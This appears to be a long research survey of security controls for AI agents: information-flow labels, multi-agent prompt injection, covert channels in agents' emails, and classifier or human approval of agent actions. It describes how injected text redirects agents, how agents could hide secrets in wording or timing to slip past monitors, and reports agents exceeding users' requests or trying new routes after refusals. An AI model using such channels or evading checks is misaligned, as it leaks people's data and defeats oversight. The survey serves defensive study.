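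Peters-Gill and colleagues showed that protecting each agent separately does not protect a team. They planted an instruction in a database of job applicants, then asked a team of three CaMeL agents to send a summary of the applicants to a colleague on Slack. The coordinating agent correctly treated the database text as untrusted, but put the summary in its message to the agent that sends notifications. That agent treated the whole message as its user's request and also emailed the summary to an outside address.

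Multi-CaMeL sends instructions and data through separate channels and refuses any instruction that depends on a tool's output. On a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, attacks succeeded in 12.9% of runs without CaMeL, in 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent, and in none with multi-CaMeL. Untrusted data can still determine which branch of the plan the agents follow.

The same failure can occur when the recipient is a person. If the assistant emails a forged invoice to the colleague in accounts, the "untrusted" label stays in the monitor, and the colleague sees an ordinary message from the company's own assistant.

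### When a refusal carries information

Labels follow data that tools return, but a denied call returns no data. *Causality Laundering* (Chinaei, 2026) describes how an agent can still leak information through a denied call. An injected instruction makes the agent try to read a protected file, and the monitor denies the call. The agent can infer from the denial that the file exists, and then email this to an outsider. A tracker that follows only returned data would not block the email, because it contains nothing from the file.

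Chinaei's Agentic Reference Monitor (ARM) keeps a graph of calls, their results and the individual fields within those results. It gives a new call the lowest trust level of any data that contributed to it. ARM also records each denied call and links it to the agent's next call, because the denial may have influenced that call. ARM blocks any proposed call that such a link leads to.

ARM blocked all three constructed attacks: the leak through a refusal, an untrusted payment request that had passed through a formatting tool, and an email to an untrusted address taken from an otherwise trusted contact record. A simpler monitor, which checked only whether a value had appeared earlier in the session, missed all three. Chinaei designed each scenario to isolate one of ARM's features, so the results demonstrate the mechanism but don't measure its error rate in ordinary use.

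Linking each denied call to the next one is crude. It can block a harmless call that follows a refusal and miss a leak that the agent delays by a few steps. Followed literally, the published procedure would also block every call after a single refusal, because each blocked call counts as a denied call and is linked to the next. Chinaei suggests adjustable time windows as a possible refinement and does not claim full noninterference.

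ARM would have stopped the assistant from emailing the third invoice, because the email came directly after a denied payment. But it would have done so whether the invoice was forged or genuine.

### Secrets in an approved upload

Singh and Srinivasa tested what happens when an agent has a legitimate reason to send data out. Their coding agent ran on a local Gemma model and worked on small software projects. Some tasks required it to upload a report to an approved service, and it could also read a configuration file containing a made-up secret. In the attack tasks, the project's files contained text meant to make the agent disclose the secret or change protected files.

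They compared five configurations. The first had no controls. The second had a guard that checked each proposed call, including the destination of web requests but not their contents. The third had a sandbox with no network access. The fourth combined the guard and the sandbox, and added a mediator outside the sandbox that sent the requests the guard had approved. The fifth was the same as the fourth, except that the mediator also rejected any request containing a complete line from a sensitive file.

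A pilot of 110 runs used 7 attack tasks and 4 harmless ones, and a larger set of 300 runs used 18 attack tasks and 12 harmless ones. Each task ran twice in each configuration. Singh and Srinivasa measured harm from the files and the receiving servers' records, because a control's log can show a block even when the data still arrives by another route.

| Configuration | Harmful attack runs, pilot | Harmless tasks completed, pilot | Harmful attack runs, larger set | Harmless tasks completed, larger set |
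|---|---|---|---|---|
| No controls | 7 of 14 | 8 of 8 | 12 of 36 | 24 of 24 |
| Guard | 2 of 14 | 8 of 8 | 6 of 36 | 24 of 24 |
| Sandbox | 0 of 14 | 6 of 8 | 0 of 36 | 12 of 24 |
| Guard, sandbox and mediator | 2 of 14 | 8 of 8 | 4 of 36 | 24 of 24 |
| The same, with the line check | 0 of 14 | 8 of 8 | 2 of 36 | 24 of 24 |

The sandbox prevented all observed harm, but it also blocked every legitimate upload. The mediator restored the uploads, but secrets leaked again because it delivered them to the approved service. Singh and Srinivasa write that "destination authorization is not payload authorization." The line check stopped these leaks in the pilot. In the larger set, one attack got past it in both runs by sending the secret value without the rest of its line.

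The line check searches for text and does not track labels. A separate set of 72 runs included a rule closer to a coarse secrecy label. Once the agent had read a named sensitive file, the rule blocked all web requests and shell commands. No secret got out, but in the harmless tasks the rule also blocked all ten requests and commands the agent attempted after reading such a file.

These are small studies of one model on tasks that Singh and Srinivasa wrote, so the percentages probably would not apply to other agents. But the conflict between useful uploads and secrecy arises for any agent that has read a secret and also has to send something out.

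### Deciding what may be released

Labels tend to accumulate, because each join can raise a label and nothing lowers it. In *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) simulated this "label creep" in teams of agents, without running any language models. Concentrating the sensitive tools in a few agents reduced label creep, as did letting agents communicate directly. In tasks of 20 tool calls, four of which introduced secret data, the share of calls labeled secret was about 5 percentage points higher when everything went through a central agent than in the ideal layout. But even the ideal layout could not prevent secret labels from spreading.

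*Sightline* (2026) reduces label creep by estimating which inputs influenced a call and dropping the labels of the rest. Unlike a rule that always keeps labels, this estimate can be wrong. In tests on AgentDojo, *Sightline* let no attack through a policy on trusted data, but it dropped the labels for a small share of the attacks' data flows.

Some releases are also intentional. Dongol describes a calendar assistant that answers meeting requests with the user's free times. Its replies depend on private data, so noninterference forbids them. A company that wants such an assistant needs declassification, which means deliberately lowering the label on chosen information. The company might make the free times public and keep the reasons for busy times secret.

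Labels cannot determine what to declassify, so someone has to write a release policy for each task. The policy is easiest to write when the output has a fixed form. Singh and Srinivasa tested a policy that allowed uploads to contain only a fixed public message. The first version blocked both attacks, but it also blocked both harmless uploads because a line break was written slightly differently. A version that accepted such variations let the harmless uploads through and still blocked the attacks, in two runs of each.

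A list of permitted messages does not work for free text. Suppose the assistant must write a project summary for a customer without revealing the company's costs. A person or program has to read the summary and judge whether it reveals those costs before anyone lowers its label, and labels were supposed to make that judgement unnecessary. The agent must also be prevented from influencing the decision. Chinaei argues that whatever raises the trust level of data must be outside the language model and resistant to manipulation.

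Garby and colleagues designed a programming language in which every such exception is an explicit instruction that an auditor can find. They also proved that an exception for integrity leaves the secrecy guarantee intact, and vice versa. This limits the damage from a bad exception, but the auditor still has to decide whether each exception is justified.

Dongol tries to avoid release policies by comparing the agent with a reference agent that has the same plan and monitor but never obeys untrusted text. The agent is "relatively secure" if injections let an attacker distinguish only secrets that the attacker could also distinguish through the reference agent. The calendar assistant meets this definition even if an injected instruction makes it reveal the user's free times, because a genuine meeting request would have revealed them too. The assistant fails if the injection also makes it reveal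 a password reset code.

Dongol proved that a monitor can guarantee relative security for any plan if, when the agent first reads untrusted text, the monitor permanently withdraws every tool an injection could call. The theorem assumes that each injection causes a single call at a time fixed in advance. Under this rule, the calendar assistant could not reply to an email after reading it.

The comparison can also be too lenient. Suppose the task lets an outsider guess a secret and learn only whether the guess is right. An injection that reveals the whole secret would still count as relatively secure, because for any two possible secrets there is a guess that distinguishes them. Whoever approves the plan also still decides what the agent may release.

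### Harm from trusted data

Suppose an engineer asks the assistant for a script that archives customer records more than a year old. The assistant uses only the request and the company's own documentation, but it reverses a date comparison, and the script deletes the current records. All the data was trusted and nothing secret left the company, so every label check passes. The script would also pass if a model had written it that way on purpose.

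Bhattarai and Vu's distinction between authorization security and overall safety therefore applies to label checks too. Labels can prevent a stranger's text from determining the payee or a payroll figure from reaching a supplier, but someone has to read or test the script to find the error in it.

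## Covert channels and the harm a small leak can do

A strict label check would stop an assistant that has read a secret from writing to outsiders. Most companies would have to relax the check, because suppliers and customers expect replies. But an email can carry a secret in its choice of words or in when it is sent, even if the text never mentions it. Security engineers call this a covert channel, a way of passing information through something not meant to carry it. The classical response is to estimate how much information the channel can carry and then reduce that amount, which protects long secrets much better than short ones.

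### The confinement problem

*A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) describes a customer who runs someone else's program, the "service", on confidential data. The service's owner must not learn the data but has to receive a bill. Lampson noted that a service can also harm the customer by doing its job badly, but the wrong results are then evidence of the harm, whereas a leak usually leaves no sign.

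A service can leak a customer's data through the amount it bills. Suppose the job should cost about 100 euros and the customer can't check the price to the cent. Any amount from 100.00 to 100.99 euros looks plausible, so the service can choose among 100 amounts. A choice among *k* options can carry up to log₂ *k* bits, where one bit answers one yes-or-no question, so this bill can carry about 6.6 bits. Lampson thought that restricting the form of bills could reduce the leak to "a few bits or tens of bits", but that removing it completely would take more far-reaching measures.

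Lampson proposed "masking", in which the customer determines everything the service puts into the channel. The owner publishes the pricing rules, the customer computes the bill from them, and the service can only accept or reject the job. Industrial purchase orders already worked this way.

Lampson also required a confined program to keep no memory between uses. Otherwise the program could collect a customer's data and return it to the program's owner the next time the owner ran it. An AI assistant that keeps notes from one task to the next doesn't meet this requirement.

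### Kinds of channel

Information can leak through a channel that exists for communication, through stored data, or through timing.

| Kind | How the information travels | On a shared computer | With the company assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended | In a message that the system has good reason to send | The amount of a bill | The wording of an email |
| Storage | One program changes something stored, and another detects the change | Whether a directory is empty | Whether a slot in a shared calendar is free |
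| Timing | One program affects when something happens or how long it takes | How busy the processor is | Whether an email goes out at 9:00 or 9:05 |

Lampson used "covert" only for channels like processor load, and called the bill a "legitimate" channel. Later standards also count storage channels as covert. The wording of an email fits the broader definition above too, because the wording is meant to convey the email's message, not a secret.

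*A Guide to Understanding Covert Channel Analysis of Trusted Systems* (Gligor, 1993) describes a storage channel in Unix, which refuses to delete a directory that still contains files. A program with access to secrets either puts a file in a directory or leaves it empty. A program without that access then tries to delete the directory and learns one bit from whether the deletion succeeds. A monitor that checks every operation does not prevent this, because the policy permits each operation.

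Covert channels can also carry instructions into a program. In another of Gligor's examples, a company's accounts program contains hidden malicious code. A user with no authority over payments uses a covert channel to signal to that code, and the program prints cheques it should not.

### Finding channels and reducing their capacity

Lampson doubted that anyone could rigorously identify every channel in a system of even moderate complexity. Richard Kemmerer later proposed a systematic search, the shared resource matrix, which Gligor describes in steps:

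1. List every operation that programs can ask the system to perform.
2. Draw a table with a row for each operation and a column for each shared property, such as whether a file is locked. Mark whether the operation reads or modifies the property.
3. Add indirect reads. If an operation reads *x*, and the system sets *x* according to *y*, then the operation also reads *y*.
4. Look for properties that a program with secrets can modify and a program without clearance can read.
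5. For each one, work out whether two programs could really use it to communicate.

The result depends on how well the analyst knows the system. Gligor compared a search based on Unix manuals with an automated analysis of the source code and found that the search of the manuals had missed about half of the relevant operations for one property and a third for another. For an email assistant, the properties would have to include every choice of word, order and emphasis, which no manual lists.

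The next step is to estimate each channel's capacity, the highest rate at which it can carry information without errors. Jonathan Millen's method counts *N*(*t*), the number of different messages that two programs could send in time *t*, and computes

*C* = lim (log₂ *N*(*t*)) / *t* as *t* grows without limit.

On a desktop computer of the time, the directory channel could carry about half a bit per second. Another channel, which used the system's table of open files, reached about 48 bits per second.

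Engineers can remove a covert channel by giving each security level its own resources, or reduce the channel's capacity by adding delays and noise. One system randomised the clocks that programs could read, which reduced its speed by 5 to 6%. Engineers can also record the use of a channel to discourage it. The record may show that two programs communicated, but not what information they exchanged, because the sender can encrypt it first.

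The US Department of Defense (1985) turned this approach into requirements in *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria*, a standard for grading secure computer systems that is better known as the Orange Book. Developers had to search thoroughly for storage channels to reach class B2, and for timing channels as well to reach B3. Class A1 also required formal methods. The Orange Book called covert channel rates above 100 bits per second "high" because many terminals ran at about that speed. It considered rates below 1 bit per second acceptable in most settings, and advised that systems be able to record the use of channels faster than 1 bit in 10 seconds.

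Gligor acknowledged that no specific policy justified the two lower figures. A channel of 1 bit per second takes more than 18 days to leak a document of 200,000 characters (1.6 million bits at 8 bits per character), but about two minutes to leak a 128-bit encryption key.

Capacity can also mislead because it is a long-run average. If a channel leaks a 128-bit key once and then disappears, *N*(*t*) stops growing and *C* is zero. Gligor warned about such "transient" channels. Moskowitz and Kang argued in *Covert Channels* that capacity alone is not enough to judge how vulnerable a system is, and proposed an additional measure, the "small message criterion".

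### Eight ways to write the same email

Suppose the company assistant has read a 128-bit key and also sends routine emails to a supplier. For each email, it can choose among eight equally good phrasings. Each choice can carry log₂ 8 = 3 bits, so 43 emails are enough to leak the whole key. Nobody reading a single email would notice anything odd, since all eight phrasings are normal and say the same thing.

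This is an upper limit, because the emails leak the key only if the assistant chooses its wording to encode it and the supplier, or someone else who reads the emails, knows what each phrasing stands for. But 3 bits is a low estimate for free text. An email of 20 sentences, each with two interchangeable wordings, can carry 20 bits, so seven such emails can carry the key.

Templates reduce the capacity by leaving the assistant fewer choices.

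| What the assistant chooses | Bits per email | Bits in 50 emails | Emails needed for a 128-bit key |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of eight phrasings | 3 | 150 | 43 |
| One of two phrasings | 1 | 50 | 128 |
| A weekday, Monday to Friday, in a fixed sentence | 2.3 | 116 | 56 |
| Nothing, because the order system fills in the day | 0 | 0 | No number is enough |

A fixed sentence with one field for the agent to fill in can carry more information than a free choice between two phrasings. The text's capacity falls to zero only when other software fills in the field. This is an example of Lampson's masking, in which the customer computes the bill. Here the order system takes the customer's role.

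Even then, the assistant can decide whether to send an email. If the supplier knows that an email could come on any of 50 days, whether one arrives can carry one bit each day, or 50 more bits in total. The company could close this channel too by sending the email automatically at a fixed time every day, but it would then have little need for the assistant.

Templates work well for delivery dates and order confirmations, but badly for unusual complaints or technical questions, where the company uses a language model because the model can choose what to write. The company could therefore require templates only when an assistant has read something sensitive and is writing to an outsider.

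### When one bit is enough

Limiting the channel's capacity protects the key. If an attacker learns only 3 of its 128 bits, 2¹²⁵ possible keys remain, far too many to try. But the company's secret decision about whether to close the warehouse is a single bit, so the choice between two phrasings of one email can reveal it.

Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem*, develops this point into a general argument about AI agents. It has four premises:

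1. A capacity limit bounds the number of bits an outsider can learn. At *c* bits per message, *n* messages reveal at most *cn* bits.
2. Much of the harm may depend on one short fact, such as whether a patient has a particular diagnosis.
3. A strategic sender, meaning one that can reason about the consequences of what it sends, can pick out that fact and use the channel for it.
4. The sender and receiver share enough background knowledge to settle on the same fact without discussing it, so the channel has to carry only the answer.

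Limiting how much information leaks does not necessarily limit the harm. Suppose that fully disclosing an 80,000-bit medical record would cost the patient 80,000 euros. If the harm were spread evenly, leaking one bit would cost one euro. But if a single diagnosis accounts for 60,000 euros of the harm, leaking one bit can cost 60,000 euros.

The first premise is standard information theory, and the second is clearly true of some secrets. The third premise fits agents better than the programs Lampson had in mind. An ordinary billing program has no reason to leak a customer's credit score instead of some arbitrary piece of the record, but an agent may be able to work out which piece would matter most. The fourth premise relies on what game theorists call Schelling points, options that people choose without communicating because they stand out. For example, two friends who forgot to arrange a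 meeting place might both go to the main station. Schroeder de Witt cites experiments in which language models coordinated similarly, but describes some of the evidence as preliminary. Dineen, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Despite Instructions*, found that some recent agents can pass confidential information through messages that a monitor has approved.

Researchers who study quantitative information flow already measure a leak by its value to an attacker as well as by its size, and Schroeder de Witt does not claim to have discovered that a leak's harm can be out of proportion to its size. These researchers usually specify in advance what the attacker wants, whereas strategic agents may themselves choose the most damaging fact to leak.

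### When a capacity limit still protects

According to Schroeder de Witt, a limit on capacity supports a conclusion about harm if at least one of these conditions holds:

- The sender is not strategic.
- The sender and receiver have too little in common to settle on the same harmful fact.
- The remaining capacity is below the entropy of the most harmful fact they could choose. Entropy is the average number of bits needed to convey a fact, given what the receiver already expects.

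Prompt injection makes it hard to rely on either of the first two. An attacker who hides instructions in a document can decide in advance which fact to ask for and which phrasing stands for each answer. If the same attacker later reads the emails, the assistant needs no strategy of its own and has nothing left to coordinate with the reader.

The entropy condition is easy to meet for a long key but very strict for a short fact. If the supplier thinks the warehouse is equally likely to stay open or close, the entropy is 1 bit. If 1% of patients have a certain diagnosis, the entropy of whether a given patient has it is only about 0.08 bits.

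Keeping the leak just below the secret's entropy isn't enough to prevent harm either. Half a bit of information about the warehouse decision could let the supplier guess correctly 89% of the time, compared with 50% without the leak. Elsewhere in the paper, Schroeder de Witt sets a stricter standard, which requires the channel to carry almost no information about the harmful fact. For a secret like the warehouse decision, meeting that standard amounts to removing the channel.

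### Whether better monitors restore the balance

One might object that progress in AI helps both sides, since a more capable monitor should be better at interpreting messages, testing agents and finding hidden channels.

Schroeder de Witt accepts that monitors improve but argues that agents gain more. Agents can disguise a message so that a monitor misinterprets it. They can also learn to verify each other's identity, so an overseer can no longer test them by posing as another agent. If a monitor reduces a covert channel's capacity, they can use what remains to send the most harmful fact. The skills involved, such as planning and writing software, also make agents useful, so developers are unlikely to leave them out.

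This reply is strongest against monitors that only read messages. Cryptographers have designed schemes for hiding information in messages so that no reasonably fast program can tell them from ordinary ones, given certain assumptions about the channel and what the two parties share. But Schroeder de Witt notes that none of these schemes has a general guarantee against a monitor that deliberately alters the messages. A monitor that rewrites every email could therefore destroy a hidden message without detecting it.

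The company also has the advantage of knowing its own secrets, which the reply leaves out. It can use a capable model to work out which facts would do the most harm if they leaked, and then keep those facts away from any assistant that writes to outsiders.

Agents may not always gain more than monitors, but the main argument doesn't depend on whether they do. However good the monitor is, a guarantee that at most one bit leaks doesn't limit how much harm that bit can do.

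### Checks on outgoing messages

Current defences mostly act where messages leave the system. *AgenticOS* proposes sending requests in batches at fixed times, so that their exact timing reveals less, and padding messages to standard sizes. It also proposes rate limits and, for the most sensitive cases, fixed templates. It says these measures cannot eliminate covert channels, because an agent can still choose whether to make a call or which of several acceptable summaries to write. The design is conceptual, and the paper reports no measurements.

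Metere (2026), in *An Application-Layer Multi-Modal Covert-Channel Reference Monitor for LLM Agent Egress*, built and tested a monitor for outgoing messages. It first converts text to a standard form, for example by removing invisible characters. Later stages can replace interchangeable words and sentence forms with a single version, so that the choice between them carries no information. If this reduced the assistant's eight phrasings to one, their capacity would fall from 3 bits to zero. The monitor can also release messages at regular intervals so that their timing carries no information.

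Each destination also has a budget for hidden bits, which refills at a set rate. The monitor estimates how many bits each message could hide and subtracts that number from the budget. Once the budget is empty, it delays or cancels further suspicious messages.

Metere tested the monitor with fifteen programs that hid random bits in text, images, audio or message timing, and measured how much information a matching decoder could recover. With every stage active, fourteen of the channels carried nothing. The other used the average brightness of images, and the monitor could only limit it, by default to 3 bits per image. The default settings for text removed only about 60% of the capacity on average. Under these settings, the stages that change wording only record the changes they would have made, to avoid damaging legitimate messages. Methods based on word choice therefore still worked, although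 the monitor flagged every attempt.

The zeros apply only to the methods Metere tested. Metere acknowledges that no finite set of rules covers every feature of style, such as the order of clauses. Having another language model rephrase the whole message, an optional stage, should remove more, but Metere left this stage out of the measurements because its output varies from run to run. The message might also contain instructions that subvert the rephrasing model. If that model is unavailable, the monitor sends the message without rephrasing it.

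Rephrasing also has a limit that better models would not remove. Suppose the assistant may mention any one of eight true facts about an order. A faithful paraphrase changes the words but keeps the fact, so the choice of fact can still carry 3 bits. The monitor could remove this channel only by deciding which facts the email should contain.

The defences have other drawbacks. Releasing messages at regular intervals slows the assistant's replies, and the budget can penalise harmless attachments that resemble hidden data. The monitor checks only message text, plus images and audio if the surrounding system passes them to it. Other parts of a message, such as delivery information, need separate checks.

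Metere's stated aim is to make it impractical to leak a key or a customer record at a useful rate, and the paper notes that an agent can always leak one bit by choosing whether to send a message. That aim is sensible for the key, though the company could also keep the key from the assistant, since no email to a supplier requires it. Whether the warehouse will still be open next month is harder to keep secret by either method, because an honest answer about that month's deliveries depends on it.

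## Classifiers and people as judges of an action

A counter can enforce a payment cap, but it can't determine whether an email reveals the company's costs, or whether "tidy up the old records" authorises the assistant to delete a table. The monitor can refer such questions to a judge, which may be a classifier, a language model or a person. Mediation stays complete because every action still passes through the monitor, but any of the judge's verdicts can be wrong. Ray's theorem about gates assumes correct answers, so the judge has to be assessed by its error rates instead.

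### Two error rates and the curve between them

The miss rate, β, is the share of forbidden actions that the judge allows. The false-block rate, α, is the share of permitted actions that it blocks. Suppose the assistant proposes 10,000 actions and 100 of them are forbidden. A judge with a miss rate of 11% and a false-block rate of 1% lets 11 forbidden actions through and blocks the other 89, along with 99 permitted ones. More than half of the actions it blocks should have been allowed, because permitted actions are so much more common.

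Many judges give each action a risk score, and the monitor blocks every action that scores above some threshold. Lowering the threshold reduces misses but increases false blocks. Plotting the two rates for every threshold gives a trade-off curve, known as an ROC curve, which runs from blocking every action to blocking none.

Ray applies a classical result by Neyman and Pearson to find the best possible curve. Let *I* be whatever the judge can observe before the action runs, and let roc(β) be the lowest false-block rate that any rule using *I* can reach with a miss rate of at most β. The rule that reaches it ranks every possible observation *x* by the ratio

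P(*x* | forbidden) / P(*x* | permitted)

and blocks the observations with the highest ratios first, until the miss rate is low enough. This order prevents the most misses for each false block. If the last observation on the list would block more than necessary, the rule blocks it only some of the time, at random.

No rule that uses the same information can get below this curve, not even a vote among several judges or repeated queries to one judge. A more capable model may still help, since a real judge can do worse than the best rule for the text it reads. Once a judge reaches the curve, only more information can improve its decisions. Extra information never makes the best possible rule worse, but a particular judge may use it badly.

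In the extreme case, forbidden and permitted actions look identical to the judge, as when a forged invoice looks just like a genuine one. Any judge that blocks such actions with probability *p* has a false-block rate of *p* and a miss rate of 1 − *p*, which add up to 100%.

### Errors over a long run

A low miss rate can still produce frequent misses over a long run. Let *q* be the chance that a step is forbidden. The chance that a step is both forbidden and missed is *q*β, so the chance of at least one miss in *H* independent steps is

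1 − (1 − *q*β)^*H*.

If 1% of steps are forbidden and the judge misses 11% of those, the chance of at least one miss in 100 steps is about 10%.

| Steps | Chance of at least one miss |
|---|---|
| 10 | 1.1% |
| 100 | 10.4% |
| 1,000 | 66.7% |

To keep the chance below 1% over 1,000 steps, the judge would need a miss rate of about 0.1%.

The formula assumes that every step has the same chance of being forbidden and that the judge's errors are independent. Real runs may satisfy neither condition. Suppose every step is forbidden in one run out of a hundred, and no steps are forbidden in the others. On average 1% of steps are still forbidden, but only about 1% of runs contain a miss, and each of those contains about eleven misses. Even without independence, *Hq*β is an upper limit on the chance that a run contains a miss, here 11%, as long as *q* and β are the right averages.

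The averages can change. An attacker who finds wording that the judge misreads can use it again, which raises β. An agent that keeps trying after a refusal raises *q*.

Ray also gives a way to choose the threshold without assuming independence within a run. To keep the chance of a miss in *H* steps below δ, the designer collects examples of forbidden actions and sets the threshold so that the expected miss rate is at most δ/*H*. For a 5% limit over 100 steps, the miss rate can be at most 0.05%, and with fewer than 1,999 examples the procedure can only meet that target by blocking everything. The examples must also resemble the forbidden actions that the agent will later propose, which is hard to ensure when an attacker chooses those actions.

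### Ray's experiments

Ray tested 23 judges on 132 short instructions from AgentDojo, 97 of them ordinary tasks and 35 attackers' goals. Depending on the judge, a random attacker's goal got a higher score than a random ordinary task 66% to 86% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Larger models were not consistently better. When Ray set thresholds for a miss rate of at most 5%, all 23 judges had to block everything, because there were too few attack examples to justify a looser threshold. With a 10% target, one of the better judges, Gemma-2-9B, missed about 1% of the attacks but blocked 78% of the ordinary tasks.

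These items were bare instructions, without the tool call or the history that a monitor would have. In a separate test, Ray built 123 pairs in which the tool call and all the text were identical, and only the source of the instruction differed, being either the user or a tool's output. A judge therefore had to know the source to tell the two versions apart. Given the source, a model with 7 billion parameters ranked the unauthorised version higher 97% of the time, counting ties as half. Smaller models were less able to use this information. One with 3 billion parameters managed 56%, and one with half a billion did no better than chance.

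Ray also slightly changed the text the judges read, without changing the underlying instruction. At a fixed threshold, the miss rate rose by 20 to 60 percentage points for 8 of the 11 judges in this test, and the results for the other three were inconclusive. A miss rate measured on ordinary examples is therefore a poor guide to how well a judge will detect attacks when attackers can write part of what it reads.

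Finally, Ray placed judges in front of a working agent and reran the AgentDojo tasks, with 949 runs in each condition.

| | Tool calls blocked | Successful attacks | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No judge | 0% | 45 of 949 | 25% |
| Lenient judge | 12% | 30 of 949 | 24% |
| Strict judge | 78% | 4 of 949 | 18% |

The strict judge prevented most attacks by blocking most of what the agent tried to do. It cut the share of completed office tasks from 26% to 16%, although no attack had succeeded in those tasks without a judge. The lenient judge's effect on attacks was not statistically significant across the task sets. Both the agent and the judges were small models running on a local computer, so the percentages are a poor guide to how current products perform.

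### What the agent tries after a refusal

An agent reads any refusal it receives and may respond by trying something else. For example, when the monitor denied the third invoice, the company assistant emailed the colleague.

In another 389 paired runs, Ray found 34 attacks that succeeded only without the strict judge and 5 that succeeded only with it. The figures for the lenient judge were 29 and 22. Ray attributes the attacks that succeeded only with a judge to blocked agents moving on to different actions. Some of the difference may be due to chance, because repeating the unguarded runs also changed the counts slightly.

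Testing a judge on actions recorded when nothing was blocked doesn't show how an agent responds to a refusal. Ray describes two agents that behave identically when nothing blocks them. After a refusal, one does only harmless things, while the other may propose a new forbidden action. A judge would have the same error rates on recordings of both agents, but it would need to block more to keep the second one safe. Telling the two apart requires running them with the judge in place.

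### A judge in wide use

Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, originally asked the user's permission before it ran commands or changed files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) reports that users approved 93% of these requests and that many stopped paying close attention. In auto mode, a classifier built on a language model decides instead. Auto mode became the default for most individual and team subscribers in August, and the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) reports that later versions start in it on every plan.

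The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that the agent can't argue for an action. It also removes the output of tools, because injected instructions usually arrive there. In Anthropic's tests, the classifier performed worse when it also saw this material. It had the fewest misses when it saw only the tool calls, but it then blocked actions that users had plainly asked for.

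The classifier works in two stages. The first is fast and leans towards blocking, and the second reasons at length about whatever the first flagged. Anthropic tested both stages on 10,000 real tool calls by its employees, 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted, and 1,000 artificial attempts to send sensitive data out.

| | Ordinary calls blocked | Real overreach missed | Artificial data theft missed |
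|---|---|---|---|
| First stage only | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage uses the same input as the first and removes nearly all the false blocks, but it produces more misses. The 17% is the most relevant figure for everyday mistakes, but it represents about nine cases out of 52, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the action as dangerous but wrongly classed it as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) has not clearly agreed to have the project's history overwritten.

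*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode on 128 deliberately ambiguous requests, such as "cancel my stale job for ticket 4812" on a system with several similar jobs. The agent took 142 actions that went beyond the request, and auto mode allowed 115 of them, or 81%. Some of the allowed actions never reached the classifier, because auto mode lets the agent edit files inside the project without a check. Anthropic allows this because developers can review such edits later. In the test, however, the project folder also held files that recorded which jobs and stored objects existed, and the agent edited those files when the usual command was missing.

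The classifier allowed 70% of the unauthorised actions it judged and blocked 32% of the authorised ones. Ji and colleagues stress that these figures do not contradict Anthropic's 17%, because they chose requests where permitted and forbidden targets were easy to confuse. Error rates depend on both the judge and the cases, so a company can't expect the rates in a product announcement to hold for its own work.

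OpenAI has a similar judge for its coding agent, Codex. The judge reviews only requests to cross a boundary, such as leaving the sandbox. OpenAI reports that it approved 99.1% of these requests in internal use. OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes the judge as "not a deterministic security guarantee".

### People as judges

A classifier that misses 17% of overreach might still be a better judge than a person. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a study with 1,053 paid testers, in which a research firm replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers blocked 143 of these 1,053 commands (13.6%), and the classifier blocked 937 (89%). Testers blocked about 17% of the commands that came early in a session and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more requests, while the classifier's rate did not change.

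In this study, the testers blocked only 6 of the 116 commands that the classifier wrongly allowed. If the testers' and classifier's errors had been independent, the testers would have blocked about 16. Requiring approval from both would have reduced the miss rate only from 11.0% to 10.4%.

The testers worked in a test environment with no code of their own to lose, and they knew they were being evaluated, though not on what. Developers might be more careful with their own projects, or less careful on a busy day. The study also reports no false-block rate for either judge, so the two can't be compared on how often they block acceptable actions. Anthropic built the classifier, published the results and sells the product, so it has a commercial interest in showing that users can leave the agent running. According to the same announcement, business customers who adopted auto mode produce about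 25% more code changes.

Other evidence supports the finding that people approve too readily. Dhanorkar et al. (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, cite earlier research in which people failed to understand permission requests and paid less attention to warnings that were repeated. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of incidents with agents and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105. In 80 of them, users had turned on automatic approval. Willison (2026), an independent software developer and commentator, accepts that auto mode is better than constant requests for approval. But he notes that it still let through 11% of the dangerous commands, and he asks for more independent confirmation.

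People also judge actions better when they have more information. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) asked 80 volunteers to approve or refuse 12 actions each. In one scenario, a user wants an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent copies the raw invoice rows into a file and later asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name looks ordinary, so only someone who knows how the agent made the file can spot the problem in the request. Each of four groups of 20 used a different screen.

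| What the screen showed | Forbidden actions approved | Permitted actions refused | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55% | 8% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43% | 10% | 23 seconds |
| Also the user's restrictions and a full log | 33% | 13% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 24% | 14% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from extra information. Organising the same facts better may also have helped, but the difference between the last two screens was small enough to be due to chance. When a violation depended on a chain of steps, volunteers with either of those screens approved 7 of 30 forbidden actions. Half the actions in the study were forbidden, so the volunteers had far more reason to be suspicious than someone who approves routine commands all day.

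### What these tests count as dangerous

Anthropic's testers and classifier both judged commands that were clearly dangerous when issued. Those judgments do not measure the harm that actions eventually cause, since a command can look harmless and still run harmful code.

*Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of the command `make clean`, which runs whatever cleaning instructions a project's build file contains. It might delete temporary files in one project and the source code and its history in another. A judge that reads only the command receives the same text in both cases, so its rate of blocking the harmless run and its rate of approving the destructive one must add up to 100%.

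One test used 102 tasks in which an ordinary request led the agent to run a tool that secretly deleted or overwrote a file. Each task had a safe twin with the same request and command but a harmless tool. Anthropic's auto mode blocked the command in 3.9% of the dangerous tasks and the same share of the safe ones. The test used an OpenAI model as the classifier, so this result does not measure the version Anthropic ships. Other judges that read text also blocked similar shares of the dangerous and safe tasks.

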